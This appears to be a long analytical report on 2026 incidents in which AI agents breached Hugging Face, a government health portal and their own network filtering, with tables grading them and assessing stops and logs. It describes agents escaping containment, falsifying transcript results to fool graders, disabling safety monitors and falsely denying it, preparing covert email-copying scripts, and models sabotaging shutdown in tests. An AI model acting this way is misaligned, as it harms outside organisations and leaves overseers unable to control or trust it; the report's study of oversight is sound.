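The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further and sets a separate five-day deadline for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the full range of deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on severity, and notes that reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. ALLAI's *GPAI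 COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report when critical infrastructure is disrupted.

OpenAI signed the code, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. That exemption may cover the internal research model behind most of the July intrusion, but whether it covers GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. That was about two weeks after OpenAI stopped the test.

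### The July incident under each test

The results below are our own readings. "Contested" means that an informed person could reasonably reach a different result from the same facts.

| Scale or test | What mainly decides the result | Result for July 2026 | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Economic cost | Deviation, so not loss of control | No on cost. The failed repair makes "easy to contain" doubtful |
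| Gruetzemacher | Difficulty of regaining control | Sub-LOC, with Class 0 measures enough to stop it | **Contested**, because concealment by some agents could make it a mild adversarial case |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Behaviour and where it appears | Level 4 on its second condition alone | **Contested**, because the levels were not built for single incidents |
| INES, by analogy | Worst possible outcome and remaining layers | Between Level 1 and Level 3 | **Contested**, because nobody agrees on the worst possible outcome |
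| SB 53, first three kinds | Death, injury or catastrophic damage | Not reportable | No |
| SB 53, fourth kind | Deception of the developer and increased catastrophic risk | Possibly reportable | **Contested**, although a state official said the incident fell short |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same four kinds as SB 53 | Not in force; otherwise as for SB 53 | **Contested** on the fourth kind |
| Original RAISE Act | Failed controls and evidence of increased risk | Probably reportable, had it been in force | **Contested**, because "critical harm" sets a high bar |
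| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights or property | Probably not a serious incident | **Contested**, because stolen code and credentials might count as property |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable | **Contested**, because the main model was not on the market |

The results differ mainly because the tests measure different things. If the agents had taken the same route but done $2 billion of damage, the incident would become a bounded loss of control for Stix and colleagues and a clear case for a report in California. The INES grade for defence in depth would not change, because the same barriers would have failed.

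If Hugging Face had blocked the agents on their first attempt, Stix and colleagues' grade and the result under California's first three kinds would have been the same. But the EU code might not have applied, and the INES grade might have been one level lower if the rater counted Hugging Face's defences as a remaining layer.

The tests also serve different purposes. Gruetzemacher wants to know which emergency powers a government might need, so it is reasonable to exclude an incident that one company could end by itself. A regulator that wants early warning needs to hear about such incidents. Problems arise when someone uses a test's result for a different purpose, such as citing California's threshold as evidence that nothing serious happened. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local only that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

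### What a single grade leaves out

Even a well-chosen grade can hide a failed layer. An auditor might score companies out of ten on each of the four jobs of safeguards, which are prevention, detection, stopping and recovery. If one company gets six for each job, and another gets zero for detection and eight for the other three, both total 24. But the second company would learn of a breach only if an outsider reported it.

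None of the published scales adds up marks in this way, but the label "deviation" leaves out just as much about July. A reader can't tell from it which safeguards were switched off, which raised an alarm that led to nothing, or which held. INES is better because the worst heading decides the grade, but "Level 2" alone still doesn't show which layer failed or whether anyone has fixed it.

The remedy is to report each layer separately and to treat any overall grade as a headline. For each layer, an operator would state whether it was in place, whether the system reached it, whether it worked and how anyone knows. A few lines for July would look like this:

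| Layer | In place? | Reached? | Worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | Yes | Yes | Blocked an attempt on 9 July, but the agent got out through the package server |
| OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning | Not for this test | – | – |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Yes | Yes | Flagged activity on 27 June, but staff let the run continue |
| Hugging Face's protection of its product code | Yes | Yes | Agents' proposed change never entered the product |

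The second line is the easiest to lose in an overall grade, because a safeguard that was switched off leaves no failure to record. For the same reason, a layer that no agent reached should count as untested, not as a success.

This kind of report is longer, so journalists and ministers will still ask for one number. An operator could also pad it with trivial layers that were never in danger. This is easier to prevent if the operator names its layers before a test begins, ideally in a safety case, because it then can't choose them to suit the outcome. Listing safeguards separately can also make them look more independent than they are, so the report should include any weaknesses they share.

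## What actually stopped the system

The agents' last recorded action inside Hugging Face was on 13 July. Someone who thinks layered safeguards worked and someone who thinks OpenAI had lost control can both accept that date. They disagree about what the ending proves because they attribute it to different causes.

A safeguard deserves credit for stopping an activity only if the activity would have continued without it. This test settles many of these disputes. Suppose a guard locks a warehouse at midnight and nothing goes missing afterward. If the burglar had already left at eleven with all he could carry, the lock didn't stop the theft, even if it is a good lock.

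The test needs care when two safeguards overlap. If an alarm and a lock would each have stopped a burglar, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to get credit. It makes sense to ask what would have happened without both, and to credit them together. It also helps to ask how much activity a safeguard prevented. An operator that cuts off an agent five minutes before its budget runs out has prevented five minutes of activity, which may or may not matter.

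Most of the incidents of 2026 ended in one of five ways.

| Ending | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | A monitor pauses a session of OpenAI's long-horizon model | The operator can interrupt a system without waiting for a person |
| Human stop | OpenAI staff end a training run by hand on 20 September | Staff can stop a system once they know about the problem and decide to act |
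| An outsider's defence | Hugging Face cuts network access in July | The outsider can protect itself, which is no evidence of the operator's control |
| The run's own limit | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 uses up its budget of tokens | The run would have ended at that point whatever the system was doing |
| The system does not go through with the act | An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email but never runs them | The model held back on this occasion, perhaps for unknown reasons |

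Accidents account for some of the rest, such as the crash of OpenAI's package server on 4 July, and nobody deserves credit for those.

A time or budget limit is hard to judge. It passes the test, because the run would have continued without it, but it stops harmless and dangerous runs at the same point, so stopping one before it does harm is a matter of luck. Claude Mythos 5's session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package, and a longer session might have let it publish that one too. A developer deserves some credit if it deliberately kept a risky test short, since a short limit works even when nobody has noticed anything wrong, but not if it set the limit only to save money.

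### The training run of 20 September

The timing of an incident at OpenAI on Sunday 20 September is known to the minute, so it is unusually easy to tell what each safeguard contributed. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It had a search tool and a stored copy of some web pages, but no permission to use the live internet. When those sources did not provide enough information, it got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot.

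According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news article based on OpenAI's report of the incident, the model first asked the chatbot for the capital of France, got the answer "Paris", and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were mostly about how to reach more of the web. In the end, the model told its user that it could not reliably identify the author.

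The article also gives the times:

- At 09:50 the model received its first reply from outside.
- At 10:02 OpenAI's monitoring raised a P0 alert. P0 is the company's highest severity level and the only one that pages its security team at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).
- At 10:05 a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.
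- At 12:34 staff ended the run by hand.

The time to detect was therefore 12 minutes and the time to stop was 152 minutes. The run was open to the outside for 164 minutes, and 93% of that time came after the alert. The table shows how long the exposure would have lasted if the run had ended earlier.

| When the run ends | Length of exposure |
|---|---|
| At the alert, by an automatic stop | 12 minutes |
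| At the human acknowledgement | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes after the alert | 42 minutes |
| When staff actually ended it | 164 minutes |

The third row applies OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August. A P0 alert about a model reaching the internet from a closed environment looks like the kind of case the rule was meant for. If it applied, staff overran it by about two hours. Weekend staffing can't account for the whole delay, because someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The reviewer may have assumed the automatic stop had already worked, but none of the press accounts explains the delay.

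Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient. That is fair, but it leaves out that OpenAI had become far better at detecting breaches. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to recognise the new breach and about a day to stop it, so roughly nine-tenths of the delay came before the alert. In September, responding to the alert took up roughly nine-tenths of the delay.

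### Why the automatic stop did not work

Stan reports OpenAI's statement that the run did not stop automatically "as expected". Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions*, citing Fortune, describes a mechanism that did not function as intended. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes it in its headline as a kill switch that failed.

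These accounts don't establish whether the mechanism received the signal and malfunctioned or never received it. DonanımHaber reports that, as part of the repairs, OpenAI has begun testing the full sequence of steps that an alarm triggers. This might mean the company suspects that the signal was lost between the alert and the stop, but a careful company would test the full sequence in either case.

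The automatic stop prevented nothing, so it gets no credit whether it malfunctioned or was not connected. The distinction matters a good deal for the repair, because a malfunction might be confined to one run, while a missing connection could affect every environment set up in the same way. Readers could also take "kill switch failed" to mean that the model defeated the switch, but none of these accounts describes the model interfering with it.

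OpenAI also had a separate detector for this kind of unusual network activity, but it did not cover this training environment. The system recorded the model's requests, but nothing checked them for that pattern. The alert therefore came from the only monitor watching the environment. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's July technical report had listed among its lessons that prevention, detection and mitigation need to be independent of one another.

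OpenAI reviewed its records and found earlier attempts to reach the internet in the same way. Some had ended with a stock reply saying that the outside service had closed. According to DonanımHaber, the monitoring system treated this reply in some cases as proof that the model had failed to get online. That seems wrong, because a reply from an outside service suggests that the request got out. Even a request that never left would have been worth reporting as a warning.

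These attempts also make the 12-minute detection time somewhat uncertain. If one of the earlier requests reached an outside service, the first breach came before 09:50 on 20 September. Twelve minutes would then be the detection time for this run only, and the monitoring would have missed the earlier breach.

It is also unclear how much the manual stop prevented. The model gave its user an answer, but DonanımHaber does not report when. If it answered at 11:00, for example, it had finished its own work about an hour and a half before staff ended the run, and the manual stop prevented only whatever the rest of the run might have done. If it was still working at 12:34, the manual stop was what ended its activity, although late. The 93% measures how long the run stayed exposed, and the model may have been active for less of that time.

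OpenAI was much firmer afterwards. It said publicly that it would not resume training this model, and it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and putting the system through more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways around the defences. Red-teaming is a clear improvement, because after the failed repair of early July the only published sign that the rebuilt server was secure was three unsuccessful requests.

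### What ended the July attack

The July attack involved many more agents, and its ending is harder to explain. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They conclude that most of the agents aimed more to learn how the test's automated scorer worked than to steal its answers.

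The number of active agents peaked on 11 July. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not know why. They add that the runs came from two batches OpenAI had started at different times.

The two batches ended at the same time, which rules out some explanations. A time limit counted from the start of each run would have ended them at different times. A token limit most likely would have too, because agents use tokens at different rates. Agents that had learned what they wanted, or had given up, would probably have stopped one by one. The simultaneous end suggests a common cause, such as a scheduled finish for the whole experiment, a fault in shared equipment, or somebody at OpenAI shutting down a group of jobs for an unrelated reason.

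OpenAI staff are unlikely to have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face, because the company says nobody there had yet recognised the new breach. Kahn writes that OpenAI moved on 20 July to shut down the swarm attacking Hugging Face, but the shutdown ended only the activity inside OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face's defence also poorly explains the drop on 12 July. The company could cut agents off from its own machines, but it had no access to OpenAI's. An agent that loses its connection to a target keeps running, and its transcript continues with complaints and new attempts, whereas these transcripts stopped. The drop also fits Hugging Face's own records, in which the agents' activity fell by half that Sunday.

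Hugging Face still deserves credit for helping to end the intrusion. Hundreds of runs had ended, but others carried on, and the intrusion continued until the Monday, ending after the security team had cut network access. Agents stayed active inside OpenAI for another six days, so some could have continued the attack if the way in had remained open. Hugging Face's repairs also made it harder for them to return.

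It is less certain how much the cut helped. Traffic on the message board dropped sharply late on 13 July, perhaps because the agents had lost their target or because more runs were ending anyway. If the runs were ending anyway, the cut may have saved Hugging Face only hours of intrusion, not days.

Most plausibly, something unidentified at OpenAI removed a large share of the attackers, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest. Crediting Hugging Face's defence with the whole ending overstates what it did, and there is no good case for crediting OpenAI's safeguards with any of it. OpenAI should be able to clear this up from its job records, which would normally show whether a run finished, crashed or was ordered to stop.

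### The scripts that never ran

In the email case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing mail but never ran them, so no copying had to be stopped. It wrote them after a reset of its context, the text that a model keeps in view while it works. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as suspecting that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, though the company said it was uncertain.

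The published facts don't show that a safeguard stopped the agent from using the scripts. The agent may have reconsidered, lacked a permission it needed, run out of time, or moved on to another part of its task. If a missing permission stopped it, containment worked and OpenAI should say so. If the agent moved on, the outcome depended on a choice that might go differently next time. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agent wrote the scripts, which makes it hard to explain why the agent didn't use them.

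Rerunning the agent many times from the moment it finished the scripts would help show whether its restraint was dependable. If it left the scripts alone in all of 200 reruns, its restraint would look fairly dependable in that situation, but if it ran them in 60, the original outcome was partly luck. Anthropic's reruns of its internal research model had already shown that a single case of restraint can be misleading. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans a similar exercise for two agents that weakened the monitoring of their work in October.

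Even if the model held back reliably, that would be evidence about its alignment, and the barriers that should stop stolen email from leaving the company would remain untested. Someone also has to delete the finished scripts so that other models can't use them. In July, a different model picked up access material that earlier agents had left behind, and a script is just as easy to pick up.

### A stop order and a confirmed stop

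An operator that sends a stop order can't tell from that alone whether the system stopped. OpenAI's instructions to software developers make this clear. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the monitor finds a problem, it can block the conversation and alert the developer.

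The alert record includes a field that shows whether OpenAI has paused the request. According to the documentation, a value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block. It "does not confirm that execution stopped or that earlier actions were reversed", and developers should check their own records to find out.

Blocking the model may not stop a program it has already started. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, but the tools it uses often run on the customer's. The monitor also works asynchronously, reviewing actions while the agent carries on instead of approving each one beforehand. Suppose an agent starts a program at 3:00 to delete old customer files. The monitor flags the deletion at 3:02 and successfully blocks the model from issuing more commands, but the program needs no further commands and keeps deleting files until 3:20.

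Monitoring a request is also different from being able to stop it. Whether OpenAI can do both depends on which interface the developer uses and on how it keeps track of a conversation:

| Type of request | Monitored? | Automatic stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer interface (Responses), with one of three features that let OpenAI recognise a continued conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Newer interface, without any of those features | Yes, with optional alerts | No |
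| Older interface (Chat Completions) | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

The documentation warns that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. A company in the middle row could therefore receive every alert and reasonably, but wrongly, assume that OpenAI was also stopping the company's agents. The documentation covers a customer product, so it can't explain what went wrong in OpenAI's training run in September. But anyone who had read it would have been less surprised that an alert could arrive without anything being stopped.

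Confirming a stop takes more work than ordering one. Staff have to know about every copy of the model and check that it has received no further requests, that programs it started have ended, and that nobody is using its logins. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models across its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. Pausing a whole category of runs is safer than finding and stopping each one, because it also stops runs that nobody remembers. Even so, OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint, which received traffic until 29 July. OpenAI had ordered the stop well before then, but could not have confirmed it before that date.

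Lawmakers have focused on making sure a kill switch exists. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the US secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. Experts cited in the article doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centres, some of which their developer may not control.

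In September OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its own run, but stopping it still took two and a half hours. A legal power to order a shutdown would not have shortened that. Two days before the incident, California's governor signed a more useful measure, an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. A check that included the steps between the alarm and the stop might have found OpenAI's fault beforehand.

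### When a model interferes with its own shutdown

All of this assumes that a stop order fails for ordinary technical reasons. In May 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported an experiment in which some models interfered with the order. According to Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa intr-un test controlat*, a Romanian news report, each model worked through a series of maths problems and, after the third, received a warning that running the next command would shut the system down. In one version, the researchers also explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown.

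OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite the instruction to allow it, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied. Without the instruction, all three OpenAI models in the test sabotaged the shutdown at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 3 of 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9. The tests ran the OpenAI models through the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

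Seven in 100 is a small number to generalise from, because a model with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14% could plausibly have produced it by chance. The motive is also uncertain. Shutdown would have prevented o3 from doing the remaining maths problems, so it may just have been trying to finish them. The motive matters less to an operator than the result, because an agent that blocks its shutdown keeps running whatever its reason.

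Whether a shutdown works can depend on where its controls are. Palisade put the shutdown script on a machine the model could change, so shutdown depended partly on the model's cooperation. An operator can avoid this by stopping the agent from outside, for example by ending its access to computing power, but only while the agent can't reach the outside controls. On 19 July, in the hours after the alert, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents are not known to have used the credentials to resist being stopped, but an agent may later gain access to controls it couldn't reach at first.

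Developers have since replaced all the models behind the 2025 figures, so 7% is not a sound estimate for current models. The evidence from real runs in 2026 is mixed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to end its own task, but in October, two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring that might have led someone to stop them.

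## Whether the record is complete and can be trusted

When an operator confirms a stop, it knows that one system is no longer running. If it then calls the incident contained, it also claims that the system did nothing beyond what staff have found and that it left nothing behind. OpenAI in effect made both claims when it restarted its tests on 7 July, while the leaders of its response still didn't know about the message board. Nobody can directly observe an absence, so such claims are only as reliable as the records and the search behind them.

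### The evidence a clean verdict needs

Five kinds of evidence matter most, and each covers a gap that the others leave.

1. Records that the system could not alter. The operator has to store them, as events happen, somewhere the agent cannot write. OpenAI copied the July message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster it ran on, so agents could in principle have edited it first.
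2. Network and credential logs. These show where a system connected and which logins it used, even if its own transcript is wrong. They are much less useful when many agents share one login, as they did on OpenAI's package server, because the log then can't show which agent acted.
3. An inventory of running copies, including anything the agents started themselves. OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint in July. It has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new program with monitoring turned off, according to Help Net Security. The agent stayed under watch, but the program did not.
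4. Confirmation from affected outsiders. Hugging Face told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's package server, and the outside account where agents had stored files, both appeared in its own investigation. Two companies had reached the same facts from separate records, which is much stronger than either company's word.
5. A search of known sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of real footholds or breaches that a search would find.

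Silence from outsiders is not confirmation. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a company has shut down an agent that broke into its network. Based on similar incidents, staff estimate a 20% chance that it left a foothold. They search using a method known to find 70% of such footholds, and they find nothing.

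Among 1,000 companies in that position, the agent would have left a foothold in 200. The search would find 140 of these and miss 60. Those 60 companies and the 800 with no foothold would all get clean results, so 60 of the 860 clean results, or about 7%, would be wrong. If the search found 90% of footholds, it would miss only 20, and about 2.4% of the clean results would be wrong.

| Chance of a foothold before the search | Share of footholds the search finds | Chance of a foothold after a clean result |
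|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 70% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 9.1% |

In the first row, the company searches in the wrong place, so it learns nothing however long it searches. If an operator reports that a search found nothing but doesn't report the search's sensitivity, that search could belong in any of these rows.

The company can estimate the search's sensitivity by asking a colleague to hide 20 dummy footholds and counting how many the search team finds. This probably overestimates sensitivity, since an agent may use places that the colleague didn't think of. Repeating the same search adds little because it will tend to miss the same things. If a second search used an independent method with 70% sensitivity and found nothing, the chance that a foothold remains would fall from 7% to about 2.2%.

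Finding something should usually make staff more worried, because the search may have missed something else. If an agent left three footholds and a search has a 70% chance of finding each, the search will find all three only about a third of the time. In Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, the first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and the share is lower if others remain undiscovered.

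By 20 July OpenAI knew that agents had created 22 administrator accounts, so the starting chance of further footholds was far above 20%. The company wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. That was the right choice, because a rebuild can remove footholds that nobody has found, provided staff don't copy them from the old system. But a rebuild doesn't deal with stolen credentials or files on outside accounts, so staff still need to search for those.

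### Six days at OpenAI

The main independent check on the July records is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues had planned a single visit to OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to settle questions about how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to fill gaps they had pointed out.

The reviewers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, picked by searching for contact with the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. Until then, they had thought one name on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent that was coordinating much of the work.

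The investigators also had a copy of the board, with over 70,000 messages and files. To estimate how much the transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity in the week of the attack, but captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many had short gaps. Few operators publish such an estimate. It doesn't cover agents that communicated only by other routes, although the investigators' scans suggest that those routes carried a small minority of the traffic.

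The three investigators could not read all of the material in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and checked samples by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those errors but expect that others remain.

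A subtler problem was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

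GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. The Code reproduces a post, apparently by one of the investigators, which says they had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage. Ordinary error seems the greater risk here, but giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model would have been an easy precaution.

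These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack rests on so many messages and transcripts that a few dozen mistakes would hardly change it. But most claims of containment are claims that no agent ever did something, and one missed case would overturn a claim like that.

The scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, how they behaved and why. The terms excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage. They also excluded what agents did inside OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

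The investigation is therefore good evidence of what happened during the attack on Hugging Face, but it reveals little about whether something remained afterwards. Outsiders depend on OpenAI and its advisers for that. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

### The altered transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and many worked on ways to mislead it. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they evaluated, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to spot.

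OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, seems to contradict this. It says that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors.

Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what OpenAI meant by "affected". The agents made a transcript record a false result, which would mislead anyone who relied on it even if nobody altered the transcript afterwards. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering a stored record. If OpenAI meant only that nobody had altered the stored record, the two accounts agree.

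OpenAI's statement could also be true for a less reassuring reason. According to the investigators, OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read transcripts, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests, so the false results could hardly have misled a grader or monitor.

On the most natural reading, though, the two accounts conflict. Wijk and colleagues suspect that any grader OpenAI might have used would have read the same kind of transcript they received, and theirs contained false results. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they did not address its wording. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which logs it meant and whether they contain the 96 cases.

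OpenAI has a better argument about how much the tampering mattered. It says the models described these attempts very openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor reading it would have had a good chance of noticing. Both accounts also report little sign that the agents were trying to fool people. Wijk and colleagues describe the malicious code change at Hugging Face as representative of the most severe cases they found.

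But 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Large, successful tampering might also leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators reply that they would then also expect to see some cases of middling severity, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied but weaker for the following six days, when agents had much more access to OpenAI's systems.

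The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of what their commands did. To find out what the commands did, investigators need to compare the transcripts with records from the targeted machines, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could describe the terms publicly and state at the start of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without this being disclosed in the text. They stated that it had not.

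These terms were better than earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. A developer that can only remove secrets has less control over a review than one whose approval is required, especially when readers learn how the developer used that power.

Critics still object that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident, and that OpenAI gets the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny. They object to OpenAI's terms, not the quality of the investigators' work. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. It does not need an airline's invitation, and it publishes its own conclusions.

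The investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked. METR took no payment apart from the credits.

Both sides are partly right. The report contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, including the 96 transcripts, so it is hard to argue that the company controlled the findings. But it did control the questions, which mattered more. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's repairs, so they could not show whether the repairs worked, however candid they were.

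The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more ambitious plan that METR set out on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would ask what happened, which part of the model's training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner through narrower inquiries.

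| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the model's training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

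The first row involves a conflict between safety measures. Encrypting the main model was sensible containment, but it also stopped everyone, including OpenAI's own researchers, from rerunning the model to see how readily it would do the same thing again. A developer could keep one copy for investigators on a machine with no network connection, although that copy would need guarding too.

### An agent's own account

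An agent's own answers are weak evidence, even though the agent is the easiest source to consult when the logs are poor. Two cases from October 2026 show why. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed them on 20 October. Both happened during routine coding work, and neither led to a break-in at an outside service, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes.

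On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. The agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, but then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. Afterwards it told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. This was true, but it did not mention the suppressed alerts, which the researcher most needed to know about.

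On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It reported the work as finished without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly, it said it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI says the denial was incorrect.

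In the first case, a direct question might have revealed the truth, but in the second, the user asked one and got a false answer. It isn't clear whether the agent lied or misjudged its own work, but the difference matters little to anyone relying on the answer, because either way the user would be wrong about the monitor. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for why the agents weakened the monitoring, and it is testing whether its models tend to avoid being watched.

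The damage to the record was different in each case. On 3 October the monitor kept recording its findings, so staff could reconstruct events later even though nobody received an alert. The Astra agent's version of the software had no monitor, so if it had gone into use, its record would have shown no problems even if some had occurred.

An agent's account can still be a useful lead. If the agent admits to creating a login, staff can look for it, and a false admission wastes little of their time. But to check a denial, they have to do the whole search anyway. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. This would help with the Astra problem, because a missing monitor would itself be a reason to stop the workload.

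### The Medicare portal

Some breaches come to light only long after people have reached a verdict. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health insurance programme. The agent reached public and non-public files.

OpenAI found the activity on 11 August while reviewing its records for misbehaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email. OpenAI took 54 of those days to detect the activity and another 30 to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister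 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts".

The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Its inquiry will also examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without OpenAI's review, the breach might never have been discovered.

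When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the Australian breach was already 33 days old, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about it. Anyone listing the outside organisations that OpenAI's agents had broken into would have missed a government agency, even using everything both of them knew. The breach also came nine days before the June alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff would have found it much harder to let the ExploitGym run continue if they had known about it.

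Published lists of incidents can mislead in the same way. On 16 September OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that do not appear to include the Australian case. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework has a slower reporting process for cases that affect outsiders, for security reasons. This may be sensible, since announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it invites other attackers. But it also means the most serious cases are likely to be among those missing from the list at any given time.

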